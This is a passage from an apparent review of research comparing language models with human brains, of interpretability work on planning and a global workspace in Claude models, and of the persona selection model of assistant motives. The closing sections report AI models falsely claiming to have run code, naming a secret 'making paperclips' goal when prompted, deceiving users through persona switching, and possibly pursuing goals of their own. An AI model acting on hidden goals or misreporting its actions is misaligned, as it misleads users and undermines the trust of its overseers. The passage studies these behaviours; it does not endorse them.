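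This trend could have come from differences in training text, so the researchers also compared four GPT-Neo models trained on the same text. The larger ones again did better, with significant gains over the smallest at about a third of the electrodes. But across all families, the improvement leveled off around 7 billion parameters, and one model with 66 billion did worse. The models date from 2019 to 2023, so the trend may not continue in the much more capable models of 2026.

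Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, compared the order of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers with the timing of brain responses. For each layer, they found the delay after the start of a word at which it best predicted brain activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, a region important for language, later layers best predicted activity at longer delays. The correlation between layer number and delay was 0.85 there, 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole. The middle superior temporal gyrus, which is nearer the areas that first process sound, showed no clear order.

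These high figures measure how regularly the best delay increases from layer to layer, not how accurately any layer predicts brain activity. The data came from nine patients, seven of whom had electrodes in the relevant regions, and the temporal pole had only six electrodes. The main analysis used only words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly. Still, the pattern also appeared with Llama 2 and is some of the best evidence that models and brains process language in a similar order.

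It is less clear how closely layers match stages of brain processing. Hong and colleagues found that the layers that best predicted brain activity were relatively earlier in larger models. In the smallest GPT-Neo model, the best layer also differed between brain regions, roughly in the expected order. In the largest, the best layer for most electrodes was in the first quarter of the model, and the regional order was visible only within the first half. The timing of the brain responses hardly depended on the model. If each layer corresponded to a particular step in the brain, the correspondence would have to change with the model's size.

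### Neighboring sentences in the test set

A brain score should measure how well an encoding model predicts responses to new text. But Schrimpf and colleagues assigned individual sentences to the training and test sets at random. In a four-sentence passage, the weights might be fitted to the first, second and fourth sentences and tested on the third. Brain signals change slowly, so the response to the third sentence resembles the responses to its neighbors partly for reasons unrelated to its words.

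For *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a comparison program that uses no information about language. It gives each sentence a vector with a large number in that sentence's own place, smaller numbers in the places of its neighbors in the same passage, and zeros everywhere else. These vectors show which sentences are close together in time, but not what they mean. With random train-test splits, this program predicted fMRI responses to the passages better than GPT-2 XL did.

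The same group extended the work to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). They report that the program matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three sets of recordings. The program accounted for more than 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained in the passages, more than 50% in the sentences and nearly all in the stories.

The solution is to hold whole passages, sentences or stories out of the training set. The comparison program then scores zero, because nothing it learned applies to a new passage. GPT-2 XL's score falls but stays above zero. The reanalysis also found that, on the passages, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored best with random splits, while its middle layers scored best with whole passages held out. Some of the 2021 conclusions fail as well. Transformers trained to predict the next word lose their general advantage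 over other kinds of language model. Most importantly, among models that take context into account, better next-word prediction no longer reliably goes with a higher brain score, and that correlation had been the main support for the claim about prediction.

### Sentence length, position and single words

Even with proper test sets, simple features of the text account for much of GPT-2 XL's score. To measure this, Feghhi and colleagues predicted brain responses from the simple features, from GPT-2 XL, and from both together. If *R*² is the share of variation in new responses that each explains, the share of GPT-2 XL's success that the simple features account for is

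1 − [*R*²(both) − *R*²(simple features)] / *R*²(GPT-2 XL)

For example, if the simple features explain 3% of the variation, GPT-2 XL explains 4% and both together explain 5%, the simple features account for half of what GPT-2 XL explains. The table shows this share for the two experiments with passages, as the researchers added more features.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
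| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also fixed word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

A fixed word vector is the same wherever the word appears, so "mouse" has one vector for both the animal and the computer device. Most of GPT-2 XL's brain score on these recordings therefore didn't depend on its ability to combine words in context, which is a transformer's main advantage over older methods. Context did add to the score, but only by a small amount.

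Sentence length and position accounted for at least 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained about brain activity. The model adds a vector to each token to mark its position, and even random position vectors give sentences at the same place in a passage similar activations. Its first MLP also turns numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average, so when researchers add up the activations for all the tokens in a sentence, longer sentences get larger totals. The untrained model's score therefore doesn't support the idea that the transformer architecture computes as the brain does.

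### What survives the criticism

Hadidi and colleagues do not reject the whole field. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had mixed neighboring sentences in this way. Studies with longer, more natural stories often still find that models fit brain activity better when they predict words better. The three original sets of recordings are also small, which puts a model with thousands of activations at a disadvantage against a few simple features.

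In the ECoG recordings, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, which may reflect the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A program that uses only a word's position will also predict that rise. Position can therefore replace GPT-2 XL as a predictor here, so the recordings can't show whether GPT-2 XL has this process in common with the brain or only tracks position.

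Some of the 2021 study's authors seem to have accepted the methodological point. Idan Blank co-wrote both the original study and the critique. Greta Tuckute and Evelina Fedorenko, who also co-wrote the original, have since worked on a new analysis of the passage recordings that holds out whole passages and cites Hadidi and colleagues as the reason.

The resemblance also appears in other data under stricter tests, which is the best answer to the criticism. Hong and colleagues tested their predictions on continuous segments of the podcast. A trained GPT-Neo model predicted brain activity significantly better than an untrained copy at every layer, and much better than fixed word vectors or features of the speech sounds. Sentence position and slow drift would not easily produce both results. Trained models therefore do share some information with brains beyond simple properties of the text, although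 the figure of 100% of the explainable signal was a large overestimate.

### One story in three languages

Even when a model's activations do predict brain activity, the result still needs interpretation. Two studies from 2026 used the same fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*, 49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. The story lasted more than an hour and a half in each language, and both studies tested their predictions on complete held-out sections.

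*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied multilingual BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The model's activations predicted activity in many of the same brain regions in all three languages studied. But in most regions, most pairs of layers predicted brain activity about equally well, even though the activations changed considerably from layer to layer. The researchers found no steady progression from early layers matching sensory regions to late layers matching regions that handle more abstract information, whether in multilingual BERT, GPT-2 or Mistral 7B.

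Overall, fixed word vectors explained brain activity at least as well as the model did. Within the model, though, context helped. Its last layer explained some brain activity that its input vectors did not in 46 of 416 brain regions, and in no region did the input vectors explain activity that the last layer did not. The researchers also tested two proposed reasons for the resemblance, how well each layer predicts words and how much it compresses information. Neither rose and fell with the brain scores across layers. They conclude that the resemblance is robust but is not evidence that the model and the brain carry out the same sequence of computations.

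The method may partly explain this negative result. fMRI is too slow to show the timing that Goldstein and colleagues found with electrodes. The researchers also gave the model only the current sentence as context, about 15 words, whereas Hong and colleagues used the longest context each model allowed. Without the earlier story, a model is less likely to outperform fixed word vectors.

*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared models trained mostly on different languages. LLaMA-2-7B and the Chinese model Baichuan2-7B have the same architecture and size, but LLaMA-2's training text is about 90% English, while Baichuan2's is about 55% Chinese. XLM-R is a multilingual model. The table shows the correlations between predicted and measured responses.

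| | English listeners | Mandarin listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.213 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.131 |
| XLM-R | 0.208 | 0.191 | 0.197 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.251 | 0.234 | 0.243 |

LLaMA-2's activations fit the brain activity of English listeners best and Mandarin listeners worst, while Baichuan2's fit Mandarin listeners best. Since the two models share an architecture, the difference probably comes from what they learned. The evidence covers only one pair of models and three languages, and each language group was scanned at a different institution. The different scanning sites alone would not explain why the order reverses between the models.

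This result shows that a brain score depends heavily on what a model has learned, so researchers cannot read it as a measure of how brain-like the model's method is. The result doesn't rule out a shared algorithm, because LLaMA-2 might process English much as people do but have learned too little Chinese to process it the same way.

The two studies also show that the absolute size of these correlations means little. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.172 for multilingual BERT and English listeners, while Yang and colleagues' highest average for any of the large brain networks they examined was 0.038. One study averaged over voxels in selected language regions and the other over larger areas across the whole brain, which may explain part of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

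### What information do they share?

If brain scores mostly reflect shared information, we should be able to identify some of that information. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) rated the words in a set of spoken stories on 65 properties, such as color, motion, social content and fear. They used these ratings and the activations of LLaMA2-7B to predict fMRI responses from seven listeners.

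The ratings explained 2.8% of the variation in brain responses, LLaMA2-7B explained 3.9%, and both together also explained 3.9%. The shared part is therefore

2.8% + 3.9% − 3.9% = 2.8%

or about 71% of what LLaMA2-7B explains. Most of what this model had in common with the brain was information that people can name. Other language models produced the ratings, including two from the same family as LLaMA2-7B, so the overlap may be somewhat inflated. However, the ratings also agreed fairly well with those of 921 people.

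### Rotating the axes

The usual measures of similarity between models and brains don't show whether individual units respond to the same things. Suppose one unit in a model tracks how emotional a sentence is and another tracks how much movement it describes. Each sentence is then a point on a graph with these two axes. If you rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new unit responds to a mixture of emotion and movement, but the distances between sentences stay the same. Representational similarity analysis based on those distances therefore gives the same result. So does an encoding model, because its weights can change to undo the rotation.

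In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used a measure that does depend on the axes. They matched each voxel with the single model unit that best tracked its responses to the training sentences, then tested that match on new passages. A voxel that tracks only emotion would correlate perfectly with the original emotion unit. If emotion and movement are unrelated and vary equally, its correlation with either rotated unit would be only 0.71.

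Across 12 models, a random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one fMRI experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The numbers are small, but the correlation fell for every model in both experiments. The original units also matched other models' units and recognizable linguistic features better than rotated ones did. The researchers call the axes "partially canonical" because the original units still fell well short of the best rotation they could find.

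This is a closer resemblance than the usual brain score can detect. Models and brains seem to represent similar information and, to some extent, to divide it among their units in similar ways. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, so the match is not between individual neurons. The match is also only in how the two systems lay out information, and a similar layout could arise in systems that use the information differently. Mamba, one of the six model families, isn't a transformer and carries information forward quite differently, yet it showed the same effect.

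### Taking the resemblance away

Researchers can also change how much a model resembles the brain and see what else changes. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) further trained small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to keep predicting words well while making their activations as useless as possible for predicting fMRI responses to the same text. Control models went through the same training with the brain images in scrambled order, so the images no longer matched the text.

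The researchers compared pairs of models that predicted words about equally well, but one model in each pair had been trained to predict brain activity less accurately. That model generally did worse on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with one set of brain recordings. With the other set, where the training had reduced the accuracy of brain predictions less, the results were inconsistent. Training BERT, GPT-2 and Llama models to predict brain activity more accurately generally raised their test scores.

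Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Their experiment better supports a weaker claim, that the activations that predict brain responses contain information about grammar and word meaning. Any system would need that information to do well on tests of linguistic competence, whatever its algorithm, so removing it harms the model. The control using scrambled images accounts for the effects of the training procedure, but not for the loss of generally useful information. A stronger test would remove equally useful information that the brain recordings do not contain.

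The experiment does show that two models can predict the words of a text about equally well but differ in how closely their activations match brain activity.

### Where models and brains diverge

An encoding model's errors can show what the brain responds to but the language model misses. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps using magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and tracks changes much faster than fMRI. The researchers used GPT-2 XL to predict the responses of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, then selected the 100 sentences with the largest prediction errors and 100 with small errors. A language model proposed descriptions of how the two sets of sentences differed, and 10 people checked whether the descriptions fit.

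The poorly predicted sentences tended to involve emotions and social situations, or physical interaction with surroundings. The researchers got broadly similar results from one person listening to other stories. They then trained GPT-2 XL further on questions about people's feelings or about everyday physical tasks. Each kind of training improved the model's predictions of brain activity in the first few hundred milliseconds after a word, especially for words in the matching category.

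This suggests that GPT-2 XL lacked some knowledge that readers used, and that text could supply part of it. The gap may be smaller in newer models, which have far more knowledge of both subjects. But besides understanding an emotional passage, a brain does other things, such as preparing the body to react. Better knowledge of the text would not make a model do those things, even if it helped predict when they happen.

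### From shared representations to shared algorithms

An algorithm consists of representations and steps, and brain scores are mainly evidence about the representations. For example, a system that follows a shell game swap by swap and one that combines the swaps in groups both end up representing the final arrangement. If a brain region also represents that arrangement, activations from either system will predict the region's activity equally well. Similarly, Llama represents the months in a circle but does not count forward by moving around it.

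The features that predict brain activity may not be the ones the brain uses. The review *Linguistics and human brain* points out that word statistics can predict brain activity during grammatical processing without any analysis of sentence structure. A model could therefore have a high brain score even if it solved the problem differently from the brain.

A low score is equally hard to interpret. A model and a brain could perform two steps in the same order, but fMRI could blur those steps together. A model with the right algorithm but little knowledge of the language would also fit the brain data badly. We therefore can't tell from a high or low score whether two systems are strongly equivalent.

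Stronger evidence would come from intermediate results and interventions. Goldstein and colleagues' layer timings are a start because they give some information about the order of processing, but many different procedures could begin with a word's identity and gradually add context. Guo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tuckute and others, who used a language model to choose sentences that would strongly activate or suppress the brain's language network. This is causal evidence that the model captures some of what drives the network, but the researchers changed the sentences people read, not a step in the processing. The equivalent of activation patching would be to alter one intermediate result in a brain and one in a model, and see whether their answers changed in the same way.

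None of these recordings came from people doing arithmetic, so they provide no evidence for or against number circles in the brain. They are also weak evidence about whether a model shares people's feelings. Fear is one of the 65 properties that Kolling and Toneva used, and a table of ratings for these properties predicts brain activity nearly as well as LLaMA2-7B does. The table contains information about how frightening a story is without feeling fear.

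## Which parts of a model's processing look human?

Researchers have also traced computations whose steps a person would recognize, unlike number circles and stored pointers. Claude 3.5 Haiku can work out an unstated fact on the way to an answer and pick a rhyme before writing the line. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that newer Claude models have a small set of internal representations that they can report and reason with. A leading theory of the human brain predicts the same for people.

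### Two steps to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to test whether the model had simply memorized this answer. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favor "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, which operates in parallel.

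The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. A person who didn't know the answer by heart would presumably identify Texas first too, although nobody compared the model with people.

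### Picking the rhyme first

The researchers also gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed which final word the model favored, but only when they did this at the line break. Across 25 poems, the word whose feature they activated appeared in the new line 70% of the time.

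"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. The model may not always plan, or the tools used may have missed some of the plans.

Small models may not plan this far ahead. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried similar interventions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The interventions worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, but had no effect at the line break in later experiments. An effect at the last token is weak evidence of planning, because the models were about to write the word anyway. Jacopin also cites Hanna and Ameisen, who argue from work on Qwen3 models that planning emerges as models get larger.

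### Global workspace theory

In 1988, Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialized systems, such as those for vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information that enters a small shared workspace becomes available to all of them. Someone who notices rain can mention it, take an umbrella or cancel a picnic, but cannot describe how their visual system detected the drops.

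*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of a similar division in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences, and their evidence concerns only how the models handle information.

People can put the contents of the workspace into words, so the researchers looked for representations that a model is poised to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change partway through the model affects what it might say. For each layer *l*, they calculated

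*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(*j*, *L*) / ∂*h*(*i*, *l*)

where *h*(*i*, *l*) is the residual stream at token *i*, *L* is the final layer, and *j* is either *i* or a later token. The average covers 1,000 texts. In a single text, a change might make the model say "spider" for reasons peculiar to that text, while the average keeps only the effect the change tends to have in general. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J*(*l*) and convert the result into token scores, as the model does after its last layer. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation inclines the model to say, now or later.

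The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. Typically, about 25 of these directions are active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and has meaningful content only in layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model.

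### Reporting and reasoning

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby".

The model could also hold something in the J-space while doing another task. When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly while the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". When they told it to ignore a topic, the topic appeared less often than when they told it to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it anyway.

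For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. If the swaps worked only because the spider direction contained some of the answer "8", both kinds should take effect at the same depth.

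The researchers also represented each concept without the lens and split that representation into a J-space part and a remainder. The remainder accounted for about 93% of the variation for the naming task and 85–90% for two-step questions. The table shows how often swapping each part had the intended effect. This meant that the new item was among the model's top five answers for naming, or that the new answer was its first choice for two-step questions.

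| Task | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the chosen item | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question | 61% | 28% | 6% |

A small part of each representation had most of the effect, and the rest worked mainly by changing the J-space. This is the strongest evidence that the J-space has a special role.

Another test was whether different tasks can use the same representation. Replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to the Chinese ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one swap would have changed at most one answer. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only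 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space.

### Tasks that bypass the workspace

The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

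They ran a similar test on line breaking, which Claude 3.5 Haiku does by rotating curves that represent character counts. While Sonnet 4.5 was deciding where to break a line, no character counts appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the counts appeared there and the model answered 46. The same swap changed the answer to 65. So the model can use a count automatically without being ready to report it, and can make the count reportable when a question requires it.

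A model may also combine familiar and unfamiliar methods in one calculation. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 appeared in its J-space at successively later layers, the same order in which a person would calculate them. The model could still use circles or a collection of rules for each addition, because the lens shows the result of each step but not how the model reached it.

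The researchers disabled the J-space by removing the ten most active directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at judging sentiment and grammar, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, and its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on math problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

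The results do not obviously separate easy tasks from hard ones. Performance fell sharply on open trivia questions but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions. The researchers cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that "automatic" tasks for a language model could be defined as those that do not need it. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, so their likeness to automatic tasks in people would need separate evidence.

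### What the neuroscientists accept and dispute

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of the theory that describes how neurons could form a workspace. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they accept that the J-space resembles such a workspace in several ways. The model can report what is in the J-space, which holds little at once and connects to many parts of the network. The model can also use the same content for many tasks, and deliberate reasoning depends on that content, while routine processing does not.

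They also stress several differences. In the brain, a faint stimulus either fades away or, after about a quarter of a second, sets off strong activity across many regions. They call this sudden change ignition, and found no demonstration of it in an early draft of the paper. The researchers then gave the model mixtures of two country names,

*e* = (1 − α) *e*(B) + α *e*(A)

where *e*(A) and *e*(B) are the input vectors for the two countries. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with α. From about 38% of the way through, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other at a threshold. This resembles ignition, but it shows a choice between two readings of one word, not separate thoughts competing for limited space.

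Twenty-five active directions also seemed like a lot to Dehaene and Naccache, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But several directions can belong to one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words at a time, and one or two in any one layer.

Other differences are harder to rule out with experiments. The theory predicts that brains have specialized workspace neurons with long connections, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing. A forward pass also lacks the brain's feedback, though Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers and tokens may partly make up for this. They add that the model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

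Their commentary is well informed but not an independent check on the findings, because they discussed drafts with Anthropic and some of their suggestions became experiments. For example, they suggested adapting an experiment in which people or animals learn that one stimulus predicts another after a short gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic then proposed a version for Claude, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, with distracting words in between. In preliminary results, disabling the J-space made Claude's predictions worse when the gap was long but not when there was no gap. In people, too, some forms of learning across a delay seem to require the workspace.

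### One workspace or many representations?

Anthropic published other invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Patrick Butlin and colleagues distinguish a set of representations that the model can report and reason with from a unified workspace that connects specialized systems. They find strong evidence for the set but not yet for the workspace. The paper they discuss does not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialized systems. Also, the lens selects directions by their influence on later words, so we should expect many of them to have wide effects even if they share no mechanism.

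Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind expected models to have some kind of working memory for a more general reason. A model that solves a problem in several steps within one forward pass has to keep the intermediate results somewhere, and a consistent format lets many parts of the model use them. If he is right, the resemblance to people may come more from the demands of multi-step problems than from anything specifically human that the model learned from text.

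Nanda and two colleagues also tried to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They found a weak effect on verbal reports and had moderate success in getting the model to hold a topic in mind. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, possibly because of experimental errors or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, perhaps because the questions were too easy. Nanda is convinced that the working memory exists but takes no firm position on whether it resembles a global workspace.

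### Which findings reach print?

Mechanisms that are strikingly human-like or strikingly strange make better papers than those that are a bit of each, so published work may overrepresent them. Nobody knows the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose researchers trace 100 mechanisms, of which 10 are strikingly human-like, 10 are strikingly strange and 80 are neither. If they publish half of the striking cases and one in twenty of the rest, readers will see 5 human-like mechanisms, 5 strange ones and 4 others. Striking cases would then make up 71% of the published mechanisms but only 20% of those traced.

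The choice of tools and tasks also affects what researchers find. The Jacobian lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, so it shows the part of a model's processing that is easiest to describe in human words. Odd methods are easier to find in arithmetic, because researchers can test every pair of small numbers and compare the results with a textbook procedure.

The choice of tasks also affects how human-like a model's processing appears. The workspace researchers designed their experiments around the theory's predictions, and compared automatic with flexible processing on tasks where they thought the distinction was clear. The results on their wider set of 14 tasks were less clear-cut. To estimate how common human-like methods are, researchers would need to choose tasks before looking inside a model and report every outcome. Until they do, the most useful figures are those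 that include failures, such as the 76 successful swaps out of 192 and the half of the poems in which researchers found no planned rhyme.

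## Where do a model's apparent motives come from?

Claude models sometimes express joy after fixing a difficult bug, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon. If a person made such remarks, we would take them as signs of what the person wants or fears. A language model could have learned similar motives from the human text it was trained to predict, or later training could have produced them by rewarding some outputs over others. Many human motives also come from the body, which a model has learned about only through descriptions.

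A motive has a content, which is what someone values, and a mechanism, which is how valuing it works. A hungry person and a novelist writing about one might both produce the sentence "I'd give anything for a piece of bread". Hormones and an empty stomach lead the hungry person to say it, while the novelist only needs to know how hungry people behave. A model could likewise acquire the content of human motives from text without the mechanism that produces them in people.

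### Hunger without a body

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". It correctly explained that sweet fruit was a scarce source of energy, so evolution made eating it rewarding. But Claude has no blood sugar that can run low. Similarly, a model learns about attachment from what people have written, whereas an infant cries for an absent parent long before it can read.

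Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) that models presumably represent hunger and fatigue as concepts. But AI assistants seldom express these states outside role-play, whereas they often express enthusiasm, frustration or concern.

Rewards shape a model's behavior directly, rather than describing it, much as evolution or upbringing shapes a person's. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is not itself a feeling or a need, and a model in ordinary use doesn't normally receive a score.

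### Many characters, then one

The persona selection model is a theory of how text and later training together give an AI assistant its apparent motives. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, all at Anthropic, published it in February 2026 and credit others with the main ideas.

The first step is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose Linda, a character in a story, asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. From a huge amount of text, it learns to do this for real people, fictional characters and science-fiction robots. Marks and colleagues call these characters personas.

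A model that has had only this training, known as a base model, can already act as a crude assistant. Developers give it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and it continues with whatever such a character would probably say. Further training, called post-training, then refines the character. The theory treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the Assistant gives the reply *y* to the message *x*, the probability that it is a character of type *c* changes to

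*P*(*c* | *x*, *y*) = *P*(*c*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) / *P*(*y* | *x*)

where *P*(*c*) is the probability before the example and *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) is how likely that type of character is to give this reply. Suppose there is initially a 1% chance that the Assistant is a 19th-century writer. Such a writer would use a certain old bird name half the time, and a modern writer once in a thousand. A single reply with the old name then raises the 1% to about 83%.

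Although the numbers are invented, researchers did train a model to use archaic bird names, and it began to state that the United States has 38 states. The formula is an idealization because training adjusts parameters gradually and can also teach new skills. Marks and colleagues think it is probably too strong to say that post-training only updates these probabilities.

### Evidence from training and behavior

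The bird names are one example of evidence from generalization. In another, researchers trained a model on documents stating that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's responses. The theory could also explain why training a model on narrow misbehavior can make it misbehave more broadly.

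A reader of the post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so it would also have seemed natural if training on insecure code had left a model's character intact. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate, and that the bird names were harder to explain away. The critic largely conceded the second point. The objection still has some force because most of the evidence in the post came before the theory was written down. Correct predictions of surprising new results would be more convincing.

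The behavioral evidence is that the Assistant sometimes acts like a character from the training text. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook, and a Claude model running a vending machine business said it was wearing a navy blazer. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Anthropic's training would not plausibly have rewarded that goal, which suggests that the model took it from such stories. But the test is poor evidence that the model pursued the goal, because the opening remark practically required it to name one.

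A model's warmth is weaker evidence of where its apparent motives come from than its references to paperclips, because Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly, as *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, acknowledges. Expressions of panic that make a model play a game worse are more informative than warmth, since rewards for good play should discourage them.

Another reader thought some likeness to people was unsurprising in any system that works with human language and does something people find useful, and expected a model trained on an alien civilization's text to have more in common with our models than our models have with us. Someone else replied that only a model trained on human text could predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma. Both could be right, because the model's replies to the dilemma would depend on what the text contained, while the way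 it produced them might depend mostly on its architecture and training.

### Evidence from inside the model

If post-training selects a character the model learned in pretraining, the Assistant should share representations with characters in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues cite several findings that support this. Features for sycophancy and secrecy respond to text in which people show those traits, and activating these features makes the Assistant sycophantic or secretive. Another study found a direction in activation space, the "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful professionals. Steering a model towards the other end could make it stop identifying as an AI. The same direction exists in base models, so post-training did not create it.

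This is good evidence that post-training reuses what the model learned from text. But some features, often related to refusals or to questions about the model's own emotions, are specific to post-trained models, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues add that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers using current tools would overestimate how much a model inherits.

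Some of a model's mistakes do not look like mistakes any character would make. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" with no, then said yes and apologized. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's limited ability to portray the Assistant, just as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C would write a chemist who believes it too. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any strange behavior could count as a poor portrayal. It also means that a human-like character could depend on unfamiliar computations, such as adding numbers by representing them as points on circles.

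### Does anything besides the persona have goals?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything an AI assistant pursues. They describe a range of possibilities:

| View | What the underlying model does | Where goals come from |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Simulates the Assistant, as a physics engine simulates objects | The persona only |
| Router | Chooses which persona to simulate | Personas, plus a simple tendency in the choice |
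| Shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction | Plays the Assistant for reasons of its own | The model, which could drop the persona |

The router, which switches the model between characters, is the least obvious of these. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to portray a knowledgeable character who lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. The second character is sincere, but the system as a whole still deceives the user. One reader suggested training a probe to detect the lying character and checking whether it also detects the switch.

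A post-trained model mostly behaves like a base model outside its usual dialogue format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", with no markers for the user and Assistant, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. Marks and colleagues treat this as evidence against the shoggoth view, because a model with strong goals of its own might be expected to show them outside dialogue too.

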